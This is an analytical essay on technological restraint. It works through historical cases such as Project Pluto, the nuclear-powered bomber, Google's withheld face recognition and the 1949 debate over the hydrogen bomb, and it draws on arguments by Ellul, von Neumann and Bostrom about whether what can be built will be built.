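# Feasibility and restraint in building and releasing dangerous technologies

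## Building, releasing and holding back: the distinctions

Technological restraint is the choice not to build, release or use something one could, for reasons other than failure or lack of interest. Historians, arms-control scholars and, lately, writers on AI policy study it mostly through particular decisions, many of which are hard to classify. One example is the cancellation of Project Pluto, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that the US Atomic Energy Commission and the Air Force worked on for seven years. The missile was meant to fly at three times the speed of sound and low enough to get under air defences. Its reactor ran successfully at full power in the Nevada desert in May 1964, but the sponsors cancelled the project on 1 July. A history from the Nevada National Security Site (2023) gives two reasons: the missile would have deafened and irradiated people along its path, possibly in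 allied countries, and the Air Force was already deploying ballistic missiles that could do the same job.

Whether Project Pluto belongs in a history of restraint depends on how much the danger to other people contributed to its cancellation, compared with the fact that something else could already do the job. It also depends on how far the project had actually progressed.

### Where a project can stop

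In research, people find out how a technology could work, and in development they make a working version. Testing comes next, followed by release, which means giving the technology, or the knowledge needed to make it, to people outside the group that built it. The last stage is use.

An actor can stop at one stage and carry on at the others. The United States and the Soviet Union built thousands of hydrogen bombs but never used one in war. The chemist Glenn Seaborg and colleagues at Berkeley identified plutonium early in 1941 but withheld their paper until 1946, after the United States had dropped a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki. An AI company can use a model to work on its own code without selling access to the model.

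Success at one stage can, however, affect the decision about the next. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pluto* (1964), written while Congress was still debating the missile, warned that after a successful flight test officials would struggle to justify not building a working weapon. Success could also become an argument for stopping. The House Appropriations Committee took the full-power run as proof that the reactor worked, noted that no military requirement for it existed, and concluded that further testing had no purpose.

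Blocking a late stage of a technology's development can also hold back earlier stages. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a summary of case studies from a research group concerned with the future of AI, gives nuclear power as an example. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of plants built, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, and the plants stayed expensive. Opponents of geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate, such as spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere) stopped even small experiments, partly by arguing that nobody had shown the method to be safe, which only experiments could show. The group is unsure how far this applies to AI, because developers may be able to advance dangerous systems while releasing very little, and it is often unclear where testing ends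 and release begins.

### How feasible, and for whom

A technology is feasible for an actor who has or can get the knowledge and resources to make it. Feasibility comes in degrees.

The weakest degree is knowing only that a technology is possible. Smithsonian magazine's *The World Wasn’t Ready for Nuclear-Powered Bombers* (2025) recounts how a study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology confirmed that nuclear-powered flight was possible. The Air Force wanted bombers that could stay up for days without refuelling, and it spent heavily on the idea. An audit by GAO, the accounting office of the US Congress, put the cost at about $1,040 million over 15 years. By the end, turbojets had run on reactor heat on the ground, but no aircraft had flown on nuclear power and nobody had built a prototype.

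Pluto had reached the next degree of feasibility, where a rich state can build the technology if it chooses. Theodore Merkle, the project's technical leader, said so as early as 1958: "It is just a question of do you want it or not?" Tests supported his claim for the reactor, but the missile itself never flew.

A technology is most feasible when a small group can build it. The start-up Clearview AI makes software that identifies strangers from photographs of their faces. When the journalist Kashmir Hill first looked into the company, its product looked like a technical breakthrough. According to WHYY's *Face Recognition and What it Means for Our Privacy*, she later learned that Google and Facebook had each developed the same ability earlier, internally.

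The degree of feasibility matters because it determines how many people have to hold back. If only a rich state can build something, a few governments decide whether it gets built. Once a start-up can build it, caution by one government or company does much less to prevent it. Technologies usually become easier to build over time, and a demonstration can make one more feasible overnight. After Hiroshima, every government knew that an atomic bomb would work, which the physicists who set out to build it had not known for certain.

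### When stopping counts as restraint

An actor counts as holding back only if it could have continued, had a substantial reason to continue, and stopped for some reason other than failure, cost or boredom.

The last condition excludes more cases than the others. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) examines why organisations decide not to build AI systems, or to stop building or using them, at any point from data collection to after launch. Its literature review identifies six groups of factors, only one of which is ethical: ethical concerns, stakeholder feedback, development problems, organisational dynamics, lack of resources, and legal concerns. In real cases drawn from an incident database and a survey of practitioners, the reasons often had nothing to do with ethics. Most abandoned projects are not examples of restraint, so counting them all would greatly overstate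 how common restraint is.

Google's decision to withhold face recognition meets the conditions fairly easily. Eric Schmidt, then the company's executive chairman, confirmed the first in May 2011 when he told a conference, "We built that technology and withheld it" (RCR Wireless, 2011). On the second, the technology was presumably worth something to Google, since Clearview later built a business on the same ability. On the third, Schmidt gave privacy as the reason and said that people could use the technology in a very bad way as well as a very good one. *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?*, from Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group critical of Google, quotes his remarks more fully to argue that his word was worth little. Any company's account of its own motives deserves that caution, but the public record gives no sign that the tool had failed or cost too much.

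Even this case is harder to classify under a stricter test. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* (2023) collects cases in which an actor gave up substantial value because of harms that would not directly affect the actor. A privacy scandal would have hurt Google as well as the people in the photographs, and SiliconANGLE (2023), drawing on Hill's reporting, describes the large technology companies as afraid to deploy such tools. Holding back for fear of scandal still counts as restraint under the three conditions, but probably not under the AI Impacts test. The looser test is more useful for asking whether people can stop at all, and the stricter one for asking whether concern for others can stop them.

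The second condition is also easy to misapply, because the reason to go on must be the actor's own. Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but it is unclear whether Pfizer or Moderna would have earned more as a result. AI Impacts considers this uncertainty about who stood to gain the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show actors resisting strong temptations.

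The nuclear-powered aircraft is much harder to classify. Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), includes it in a long list of technologies that people delayed or gave up, and cites both risk and cost as reasons. According to Idaho National Laboratory (2024), health officials at the Idaho site where the aircraft was to be based worried about the risk because test aircraft tend to crash on take-off or landing, and in 1957 they began burning reactor fuel to see what a crash with a fire would do. Scientific American's *Resuscitating the Atomic Airplane* also mentions public concern about a reactor flying overhead.

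But President Kennedy, who ended the programme in March 1961, did not mention any of this in explaining the decision to Congress. He cited failure and cost, saying that a militarily useful aircraft was still a very remote prospect and that a first experimental flight alone would cost at least another billion dollars. The programme therefore does not meet the first condition or, on Kennedy's stated reasons, the third.

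The need to protect the crew complicates this case. Air & Space Forces Magazine put the necessary shielding at more than 100,000 pounds, against a few thousand for the unmanned Pluto, and that weight was the main thing keeping the aircraft on the ground. Some supporters proposed saving weight by using older airmen, on the reasoning that they would die of other causes before the radiation killed them. The Air Force never did so. The apparent technical failure was therefore partly a refusal to build the aircraft in a way that would have harmed its crew. What is feasible depends on how much harm the builder will accept, so an engineer who calls something impossible may be making a moral judgement as well as a technical one. I still don't think the aircraft is a clear example of restraint, since even a lighter version would have been a poor bomber compared with a missile.

 

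Pluto falls between the two. It meets the first condition, at least for the engine. Its supporters saw a strong reason to continue. The magazine estimated that 100 of the missiles would cost under $1 billion and match the striking power of sixty Polaris submarines. But the Pentagon thought its existing missiles would be safe from attack for years and had no interest in another strategic weapon. The accounts differ on the third condition. Chapman University's *Project Pluto* agrees with the Nevada history that danger to allies was a factor, and adds that the weapon seemed too provocative. The magazine's 1964 report describes the fight in Congress as entirely about military need, and mentions the radioactive exhaust only as a problem that engineers had reportedly solved.

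When a decision may have had several causes, one test is to ask whether it would have been the same without the risk. Without the privacy worry, Google would probably have launched. Without the danger to allies, Pluto would probably still have been cancelled because it had no customer, which makes it a weak example of restraint. Such judgements are uncertain and can err in either direction. The Verfassungsblog essay warns that people looking back tend to assume an abandoned technology was never viable, and so miss real restraint. People can also make the opposite mistake and credit principle for a decision made for budgetary reasons.

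### Kinds of restraint

Restraint can mean delay, limitation or abandonment. Google's restraint on face recognition was arguably a delay. In CNN's *Google making app that would identify people's faces*, Google engineer Hartmut Neven said the technology would come out once the company had acceptable privacy models. Google angrily disputed other parts of the report but repeated that condition. Limitation means going ahead with only part of a technology, as when an AI company sells access to a model but does not publish its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model and would let anyone copy and alter it. Abandonment means giving a technology up for good, and it is often hard to tell from delay at the time. Facebook shut down its face recognition in 2021 but, as SiliconANGLE notes, kept the code. The House committee spoke of "mothballing" Pluto until someone needed it, but the United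 States never took it up again.

Restraint is unilateral when an actor holds back regardless of what others do, and coordinated when several actors agree to hold back, each on condition that the others do too. Google's restraint was unilateral, and it did not stop Clearview. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is an example of coordinated restraint, in which the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to limit defences against the other's missiles.

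Russia began work on the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, after the United States left that treaty, a decision announced in December 2001, according to *Russia gradually develops nuclear forces* (2026) by the Russian state agency TASS. In October 2025 Russia's chief of general staff reported that the missile had flown 14,000 kilometres in 15 hours, according to Castanet's *Russia has tested a new nuclear-capable missile, Putin and top general say*, which adds that many Western experts have doubted the weapon and that the United States linked it to a 2019 explosion that killed seven people. President Vladimir Putin said in May 2026 that the work was in its final stage. By August, both of Russia's aircraft for tracking missile tests had arrived on the Arctic archipelago of Novaya Zemlya, according to The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik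 cruise missile* (2026). The United States had dropped Pluto largely because ballistic missiles could always get through. A government that fears its ballistic missiles may be stopped therefore has a reason to build the kind of weapon the United States gave up.

### The four technologies

Nuclear weapons release energy by splitting heavy atoms or fusing light ones, and a single warhead can destroy a city through blast, heat and radiation. The hard part of building one is getting enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes large industrial plants to produce, so only states have built nuclear weapons. Much of the same knowledge is used to build reactors that supply electricity, which makes it dual use, meaning it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends.

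Chemical weapons are poisons such as chlorine, mustard gas and the nerve agent sarin, which choke, burn or paralyse people exposed to them. States have made thousands of tonnes of them, often from ingredients that ordinary industry also needs. Smaller groups can make them too. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo underground with sarin it had made.

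Biological weapons use bacteria, viruses or toxins from living things. A contagious agent can spread far beyond the place where it is released, whether the release is an accident or an attack. States ran the large weapons programmes, but university, government and company laboratories handle dangerous microbes every day to make vaccines and treatments.

AI differs from the other three in that its builders are mostly private companies, which sell it to the public as a useful product. Frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time, need great amounts of computing power to train, but copying a finished one takes very little. The dangers include people using a model to mount cyberattacks or design weapons, and a system acting against its makers' intentions in ways they cannot stop. AI Impacts also points out that two nuclear power stations are about twice as risky as one, whereas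 a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. In that case, a rule that almost everyone obeys would not be enough.

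## The technological imperative: does "can" lead to "ought" or "will"?

If a single AI system could endanger the world, it matters whether people can leave something unbuilt once they know how to build it. Many writers have doubted that they can. This doubt is usually called the technological imperative, a term that covers both the normative claim that what can be built ought to be built and the predictive claim that it will be built, whatever anyone decides.

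A person can believe that "can" leads to "will" without believing that it leads to "ought". The mathematician John von Neumann, who had helped design the atomic bomb, took this position in *Can we survive technology?* (1955), an essay for Fortune magazine. He wrote of deliberate climate control that what could be done "is no index to what should be done". Near the end of the essay, he wrote that "once such possibilities become actual, they will be exploited". Fabius Maximus' *One of humanity’s greatest minds shows us the 21st century* (2018) reprints most of the essay with a blogger's comments.

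### Feasibility as a reason to build

The planner Hasan Ozbekhan criticised the normative claim in *The triumph of technology* (1967), whose subtitle gave it the slogan "can" implies "ought". The slogan reverses a principle usually credited to Kant, that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. This principle makes feasibility necessary for a duty, but it does not follow that feasibility is sufficient.

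Taken literally, the slogan contradicts itself. An organisation that can build a missile can usually also refrain from building it, so if every feasible act were a duty, it would have a duty to do both. A weaker version avoids this:

1. People can build the thing.
2. The fact that they can is itself a reason to build it.
3. No weightier reason counts against building it.
4. So they ought to build it.

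Whether people can build something is a factual question, but the answer may depend on how much harm the builder will accept, as the nuclear-powered aircraft showed. The claim that feasibility is itself a reason to build something is much weaker than it looks, since hardly anyone thinks that being able to poison a reservoir is even a slight reason to do it. People who make the claim probably mean that new technology has usually turned out well, so a new possibility is likely to be good.

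It is reasonable to generalise that past inventions have done more good than harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), pictures inventions as balls that people draw from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey, and the world's population has grown about a thousandfold over ten thousand years. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and Bostrom puts this down to luck. But a good average across all inventions is weak evidence about one that people have already singled out as dangerous. Whether to build such a technology depends on whether there is a stronger reason not to, and answering that requires weighing harms and benefits, a step that the slogan "can implies ought" encourages people to skip.

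Ozbekhan's remedy, proposed in *The Triumph of Technology*, was for planners to settle their norms first and then assess feasibility in light of them. This is hard to do because people often discover what they want only after seeing what is possible.

Few people openly defend the normative claim that "can" leads to "ought", so its critics need to explain how it could influence anyone. The philosopher Hans Jonas (1973) argued in *Technology and Responsibility* that technology produces an artificial environment that people can manage only with more technology, so they have to keep inventing. Success and pride reward them for it, and in time they come to see invention as humanity's purpose, so that man becomes "the doer of what he can do". J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, described a more personal attraction when he called a design for the hydrogen bomb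 "technically sweet".

Jonas proposed a different imperative, that people should act only in ways compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". He thought this did not follow from Kant's ethics. Kant asked whether a person could will, without contradiction, that everyone act the same way, and Jonas saw no contradiction in a generation enjoying itself at the expense of later ones. He addressed his rule more to governments than to individuals, but doubted that elected governments would follow it, because people not yet born have no lobby.

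Jonas also argued that our power to act now exceeds our power to foresee, and that ignorance of the ultimate consequences is therefore a reason for restraint. But people are also ignorant of the consequences of holding back. Verfassungsblog notes that some philosophers concerned with the far future think humanity may need advanced AI to survive other catastrophes. Ignorance therefore favours restraint only if building is harder to reverse than waiting. Jonas did stress irreversibility, and building is often harder to reverse, since people who wait can usually build later, but this doesn't hold when the delay itself does lasting damage.

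Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the best-known reply to the claim that "can" leads to "ought" for computers. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's statements into questions. He was dismayed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists looked forward to automated therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers ought not to do some tasks even if they can.

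Weizenbaum had more than one reason for keeping computers out of certain tasks. One was that nobody yet knew how to make computers wise, so people should not give them tasks that demand wisdom. That argument gets weaker if computers improve. Another was that a patient or a defendant is owed respect and understanding from another human being, which holds however capable the machine is. He also opposed work on speech recognition, partly because he expected governments to use it for surveillance. Companies built it anyway, and it now helps people who cannot type. Weizenbaum was right that ability does not settle what people ought to do, but to decide which tasks to refuse, he still had to judge consequences, and he could get them wrong.

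### The prediction that everything feasible will be built

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul made the most sweeping case for the predictive claim. By *technique* he meant any method that people have worked out rationally for the sake of efficiency, which includes advertising and office administration as well as machines. Among the characteristics of modern technique, Ellul, in *The Technological Society*, lists "Automatism of Technical Choice" and "The Necessary Linking Together of Techniques". His argument runs roughly as follows:

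1. Once people know which method is most efficient, they adopt it, so no real choice remains.
2. Techniques depend on one another, so a society cannot give up one and keep the rest.
3. Nobody stands outside the system with the power to decide otherwise.

Ellul's claim about efficiency fits more cases than one might expect. The United States dropped Project Pluto when ballistic missiles could do the same job, as he would have predicted. A counterexample has to be a better method that people rejected. Human challenge trials for covid vaccines come close, since they promised faster results. A defender could reply that public trust is part of efficiency, but if "efficient" covers every reason people might have for rejecting a method, the claim is true by definition and can't be used to predict anything.

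Techniques do depend on one another, but not closely enough to support the argument. A modern city can't give up electricity and keep its hospitals running, but the United States cancelled Project Pluto, its effort to build a nuclear ramjet for cruise missiles, without giving up jet engines or reactors.

In *The Technological System*, Ellul mocked writers who thought that people need only become aware of technology to control it. He had a point, because awareness can't stop a technology unless someone has the authority to act on it. Sometimes someone does, as when President Kennedy ended the nuclear aircraft program with a message to Congress. *Confronting the Technological Society*, in The New Atlantis, acknowledges the common complaint that Ellul was a fatalist, but partly excuses him because he was writing in the early 1950s, soon after a world war and at the start of a nuclear arms race.

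Von Neumann gave four reasons why bans on particular technologies would fail. First, the sciences are so intertwined that permanently stopping one line of work would mean stopping them all. Second, useful and harmful techniques are so closely related that secrecy can separate them for perhaps five years. Third, harmful techniques have military uses, which rewards cheating, so a ban would need worldwide enforcement by an authority so effective that, if it existed, the problem would already be solved. Fourth, and he thought most important, prohibition conflicts with the whole spirit of industrial civilisation, which would accept it only after a disaster.

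Von Neumann's estimate for secrecy was good. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, and Bostrom thinks that without spies it would have needed only another year or two. But von Neumann treated the spread of knowledge as if it were the spread of the weapon. The physics of fission has been in textbooks for decades, yet Bostrom counts only nine states with nuclear weapons. The materials are hard to make, and governments can monitor them without closing physics departments. Treaties and export controls also helped keep the number low, despite many gaps and without a perfect world authority.

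The claim about the spirit of the age is the hardest to test. Google withheld face recognition without a disaster to prompt it, but one company's decision is weak evidence about a civilisation. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Of Historical Note* reprints the end of von Neumann's essay, where he was less sure of himself. He warned that most "first guesses" about how technology will change society are wrong. He hoped not for bans but for states to give up war or, failing that, for a long series of small, correct decisions.

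The most careful version of the prediction is the technological completion conjecture in *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009). According to the conjecture, if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", then people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". A technology is possible in this sense if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

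Bostrom's conjecture is about capabilities, such as the ability to destroy a city, so it could hold even if nobody ever built a particular device. It sets no date, and Bostrom says explicitly that people may obtain a capability and never use it. He compares research to pouring sand into a box. Where the sand lands determines which corner fills first, but the whole box will fill if the pouring continues.

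The conclusion rests on three assumptions: research continues on a broad front, general progress makes each neglected capability easier to develop until even a tiny effort would be enough, and nobody permanently prevents that effort.

Bostrom grants that research might stop. He also names two ways the conjecture could be false while research continues. A capability might stay too difficult however long people tried, or people might be able to develop it but never do so. The assumption that costs will fall holds for computing but is much less certain for enriched uranium, which still takes an industrial plant eighty years after Hiroshima. The assumption that nobody can hold a technology back is a guess about politics over centuries.

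The conjecture has no deadline, so no delay, however long, can refute it. For the same reason, it gives very little support to the claim that restraint is pointless. A fifty-year delay is consistent with the conjecture and could matter enormously, particularly if people used the time to develop a defence. Bostrom himself says the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive.

The prediction that "can" leads to "will" is most convincing when almost anyone could build the technology. In a thought experiment, Bostrom imagines that a nuclear bomb needed only glass, metal and a battery. The physicist Leo Szilard discovers this but cannot persuade colleagues to stay silent without giving them a reason, which would spread the secret. Even if the United States closed its physics departments, their former students would try to guess the danger, and scientists abroad would discover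 the method independently. Sooner or later somebody would use such a bomb. Real bombs are much harder to make, so the decision has stayed with a few governments.

### How technology can seem out of control

People inside a large technical project often feel that nobody is steering it, and they may be right even though people make every decision. In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) tried to explain this feeling without treating machines as agents. He used the term "drift" for what happens when many people make reasonable decisions about their own parts of a system, adjust to what the others have done, and produce a result that none of them chose or fully understands.

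Winner also described reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their goals to suit the means they already have. An organisation that has built an expensive laboratory looks for problems that need it. The nuclear aircraft may be an example, since work continued while missiles took over much of the bomber's intended role.

This account predicts much of what Ellul predicted, but it allows for exceptions. If a seemingly unstoppable force consists of budgets, contracts and habits, someone with authority over the budget can sometimes stop it. Stopping it may still be very hard, because each participant sees only a part and has reasons to continue.

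### Things that nobody built

The simplest form of the prediction, that people build whatever they can, should be easy to refute with examples. Matthijs Maas, the legal scholar whose list of abandoned technologies included the nuclear aircraft, has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, but he says that many still need much more analysis. Three of the cases in Verfassungsblog show why that analysis is needed.

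The physicist Edward Teller planned a hydrogen bomb with a yield of 10 gigatons, about 670,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. It was never built. Horror may have been part of the reason, but a general with no moral objections could also have rejected it as a poor weapon. The radius of blast damage grows roughly with the cube root of a bomb's yield, so the area grows with the yield to the power of two-thirds. Teller's bomb would therefore have flattened only about 7,700 times as much ground as the Hiroshima bomb. Ten thousand one-megaton bombs, with the same total yield, would flatten about twenty times as much ground as Teller's. His bomb would also have weighed well over a thousand tonnes, even at the best ratio of yield to weight that designers have achieved.

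Radiological weapons, or "death dust", poison people or make land unusable by spreading radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned them. These weapons too had practical problems. Material radioactive enough to injure people quickly also decays quickly in storage, while material that keeps for decades emits radiation slowly. Producing either uses reactor capacity that could make plutonium instead. All three governments kept building nuclear weapons, many of which would have spread fallout over huge areas, so dislike of radioactive poisoning is unlikely to be the main reason they abandoned radiological weapons.

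The computer scientist Viktor Glushkov promoted OGAS, a plan for a computer network across the Soviet Union, as a way to run the planned economy. A committee refused to go ahead with it after government departments fought over who would control it. It's doubtful that Soviet industry could have built the full system, but a smaller one was probably feasible and would have been useful. Danger to other people played little part in the decision. OGAS is therefore evidence against the claim that every state builds what it can, but not against Bostrom's conjecture, because other countries built computer networks and Russians eventually used them.

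None of the three is a good example of people giving up something valuable because it was dangerous. Maas's list contains more promising examples, including most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states pursued or considered and then dropped. Some entries involve no decision. For example, weavers worked for about five thousand years without the flying shuttle, which was introduced in 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it.

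A count of 160 also cannot show how common restraint is. Maas suspects the count is too low, because unbuilt things leave few traces. A weapon that exists has factories, crews and victims, and people remember the arms-control talks that failed to stop it, while a weapon rejected at a meeting may leave one memo in a classified archive, and an idea that an engineer dropped may leave nothing. People who judge by what they can see will therefore underestimate restraint.

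There is also a bias in the other direction, because anyone looking for restraint, as Maas was, will collect cases that merely resemble it. The larger difficulty is that nobody knows how many technologies people could have built, so nobody can calculate what share of them the 160 represent. One counterexample refutes a claim about *every* feasible technology, but to test a claim about *most* of them, researchers would need a list drawn up before the outcomes were known.

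In a 1955 essay, von Neumann expected large advances in automation, energy that might be free within a few decades, the transmutation of elements on an industrial scale, and deliberate intervention in the climate, also within decades. The advances in automation came, but Fabius Maximus, commenting more than sixty years later, says that very cheap nuclear electricity and industrial transmutation still look distant, and that scientists remain far from understanding the climate well enough to control it as von Neumann imagined. Four forecasts by one man are a tiny sample, but they suggest that experts' lists of coming technologies include many that never arrive, mostly because they turn out to be harder or more expensive than they look.

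### Restraint or a poor idea?

If most abandoned technologies were simply bad, defenders of the prediction can answer Maas by restating their claim as "whatever is feasible *and worth having* will be built". Examples like Teller's bomb would then no longer count against it. Some items on Maas's list are open to this objection. Electric cars had about as large a share of the American market as petrol cars in the 1900s. Verfassungsblog attributes their decline to buyers who saw petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring, but weak batteries seem at least as likely a cause.

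The most direct evidence is what the decision-makers wrote beforehand. If they described the technology as valuable and then discussed its dangers, restraint is the better explanation. Their later statements are less reliable because officials may overstate or hide the moral doubts they had at the time.

Later events can also help show why an organisation left a technology alone. Carmakers returned to electric cars in earnest once lithium-ion batteries had improved, which suggests that performance had been a large part of the problem. If an organisation still leaves a technology alone after the technical obstacle has gone, something else is holding it back. Comparing organisations with similar needs also helps, as with Clearview and Google. When a government abandons one weapon but keeps another that does the same kind of harm, as with death dust, concern about that harm explains little of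 its decision.

None of these tests is decisive, partly because restraint can itself make a technology worse, as it apparently did with nuclear power. Someone who looked only at the cost of the plants might conclude that nobody had restrained the technology.

The restated prediction also becomes true by definition, as Ellul's did, if "worth having" is read too broadly. The phrase has to mean worth having to somebody in particular, and what a government or company wants depends on its laws, its reputation and what its members are ashamed of. If all of that counts towards worth, every case of restraint becomes a case of a technology that was not worth having. The prediction is testable only if worth is measured more narrowly, such as by profit or military advantage. On that measure, the challenge trials are an uncertain case and Google's face recognition is probably a real exception, though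 only for Google.

### Believing that it is inevitable

People's beliefs about a technology can affect whether they build it. According to Verfassungsblog, investors in England avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because many people wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. By the same reasoning, believing that a technology is inevitable might lead people to build it sooner.

The historian G. Pascal Zachary takes up this idea in *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026). He begins with a remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that even if technology does not drive history, influential people's belief that it does "has real consequences". His main historical example is the letter to President Roosevelt, largely written by Szilard, that Albert Einstein signed on 2 August 1939. In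 it, Einstein told Roosevelt that physicists would almost certainly achieve a nuclear chain reaction soon, that very powerful bombs might follow, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czechoslovak mines. Germany never made a sustained effort to build a bomb, and Zachary argues that such a warning can start a race for the technology it warns about.

The example supports only a narrower version of the general idea. The belief probably affected when the bomb arrived and who had it first, but it is very hard to know whether it affected anything more. Roosevelt could act on the belief, and American work did begin after the letter, though Bostrom notes that British scientists had to press the government further. But Szilard and Einstein feared a German bomb in particular, so they were worried more about a competitor than about inevitability as such. And since fission was already public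 knowledge, some government might well have built a bomb later without them.

Zachary sees the same thinking in how American politicians talk about AI. In an October 2025 video, Senator Bernie Sanders described AI as a coming transformation and proposed a 32-hour working week, higher taxes on the wealthy and public health insurance for everyone. Zachary objects that people who think like this ask only for "guardrails" and give up on deciding what AI should be for. Sanders is an awkward example, however, because two months later he called for a halt to building new AI data centres. His case shows that people can describe a technology as an outside force and still try to stop it.

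Zachary also wants people to keep thinking about determinism. He quotes a later essay in which Winner complained that scholars who stress human choice are good at reconstructing past decisions but "distinctly impotent" on present ones. Winner wrote that most people outside universities still believe they must "scramble to catch up" with technology. Zachary suggests taking that experience seriously and studying the constraints that technical systems impose. For AI, that would mean finding out which companies, investors and governments would have to act differently for a project to stop, and what each would lose if it did.

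## The attraction of a solvable problem: the hydrogen bomb, 1942 to 1954

People carry on with dangerous work partly because of outside pressure, but some also enjoy it. A scientist can want to solve a problem simply because it is interesting and looks solvable, an attraction now usually described with Oppenheimer's phrase "technically sweet". This motive is hard to isolate because people who feel it usually have other reasons to work as well. One way to separate the motives is to look at what changes a person's mind. A scientist moved mainly by fear should respond to the enemy's progress, one moved by duty to orders, and one moved by profit to the money on offer. A scientist moved mainly by the attraction of the problem should lose interest when it is stuck and return when someone finds a promising approach.

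The American hydrogen bomb suits this test because the technical prospects, the Soviet threat and the government's orders changed at different times. Profit had little to do with the bomb's development. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) found that scientists were the first to push for it, with little lobbying from industry or even the armed forces.

### From 1942 to the Soviet bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to set off the fusion of light atoms. Teller discussed the idea over lunch early in 1942 with the physicist Enrico Fermi. Physicists then expected the atomic bomb to be fairly simple to put together, so the hydrogen bomb, which they called the Super, seemed harder and more interesting. Galison and Bernstein found no sign that anyone at Los Alamos raised a moral objection to it during the war. Teller spent nearly all of the war's last year working on the Super, while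 most of his colleagues worked on the atomic bomb.

After Hiroshima, many of the scientists recoiled from the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. In September 1945 Oppenheimer, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, who together advised the government on atomic research, recommended against building it. Compton wrote that they would "prefer defeat in war" to a victory won by using it. A few days later Norris Bradbury, the new director of Los Alamos, told his staff that another test explosion "might even be FUN" and that someone would someday have to know whether the Super was feasible.

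This kind of curiosity persisted, but it produced little work while nobody could see how to solve the problem. When talks on international control of atomic energy failed at the end of 1946, Fermi went back to supporting research on the Super, and Oppenheimer reluctantly followed. But by Teller's count, only three senior physicists worked on it between 1947 and 1949, for a combined total of about eleven months. In August 1949, Teller put the Super last on a list of subjects for a meeting at Los Alamos.

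That same month the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. Lawrence, who ran the radiation laboratory at Berkeley, began campaigning for the Super with his colleague Luis Alvarez, and Teller began pressing for it again. The physics had not changed, so fear of the Soviet Union explains the revival better than technical attraction does. Some observers thought both motives were present. David Lilienthal, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, complained in his diary that Lawrence and Alvarez were "drooling over" the weapon.

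### The advice of October 1949

The commission asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort. Eight of the nine members met in Washington on 29 and 30 October, with Oppenheimer as chair. The General Advisory Committee (1949) recommended producing more material for atomic bombs and adapting the bombs for battlefield use, but no member would endorse a high-priority programme for the Super.

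The committee expected the weapon to release 100 to 1,000 times the energy of existing atomic bombs and to devastate 20 to 100 times the area. Its designers could make it more powerful by adding cheap fuel, up to the limit of what a ship or aircraft could carry. The members knew of no civilian use to weigh against the danger. They thought that "an imaginative and concerted attack on the problem" had "a better than even chance" of producing the weapon within five years.

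They also warned that theory could not settle whether a design would work. Somebody would have to build one and explode it, probably several times. This made it hard to stop early, because nobody could find out whether the Super was feasible without going most of the way to having one.

All eight hoped to avoid developing the weapon, but they disagreed about how firmly to renounce it. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted an unqualified commitment not to develop it. They argued that its dangers to mankind "wholly outweigh any military advantage", that an American Super would not deter the Soviet Union from building one, and that the existing stock of atomic bombs could answer a Soviet attack just as well. They also hoped that by renouncing the weapon unilaterally, the United States could set an example of limits on total war.

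Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi proposed something closer to coordinated restraint. They called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the president to say that developing it was wrong, while the United States invited other nations to pledge not to build it. They thought the Americans would very probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge, even without inspectors.

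Galison and Bernstein point out that neither group fully explained its position. Most of the members had supported slow research on the Super since 1947 and did not say why a faster programme was so much worse. Fermi and Rabi implied that America might need the weapon if the Soviet Union built one, but they also wrote that atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation. Their condition makes more sense as a bargaining tool, since a government offered a pledge has more reason to hold back than one merely shown an example.

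### The case for building it

Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners, answered the committee in a memorandum to President Truman. Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. The United States must be as completely armed as any possible enemy.
2. The weapon is probably feasible, and the Soviet Union has the technical ability to make it.
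3. Moral arguments are unlikely to dissuade a government of atheists.
4. So if the United States renounces the weapon, the Soviet Union may be the only country to have it.

The argument depends mostly on its first premise, which assumes that a country needs every weapon its enemy has. The committee denied that this was true of the Super, and Strauss said little in reply beyond suggesting that the weapon might be useful against massed troops. The third premise only partly answers Oppenheimer. He thought Soviet scientists had largely imitated the American atomic bomb and might be slower to attempt a hydrogen bomb if they had no American one to imitate, a hope that did not depend on Soviet morality.

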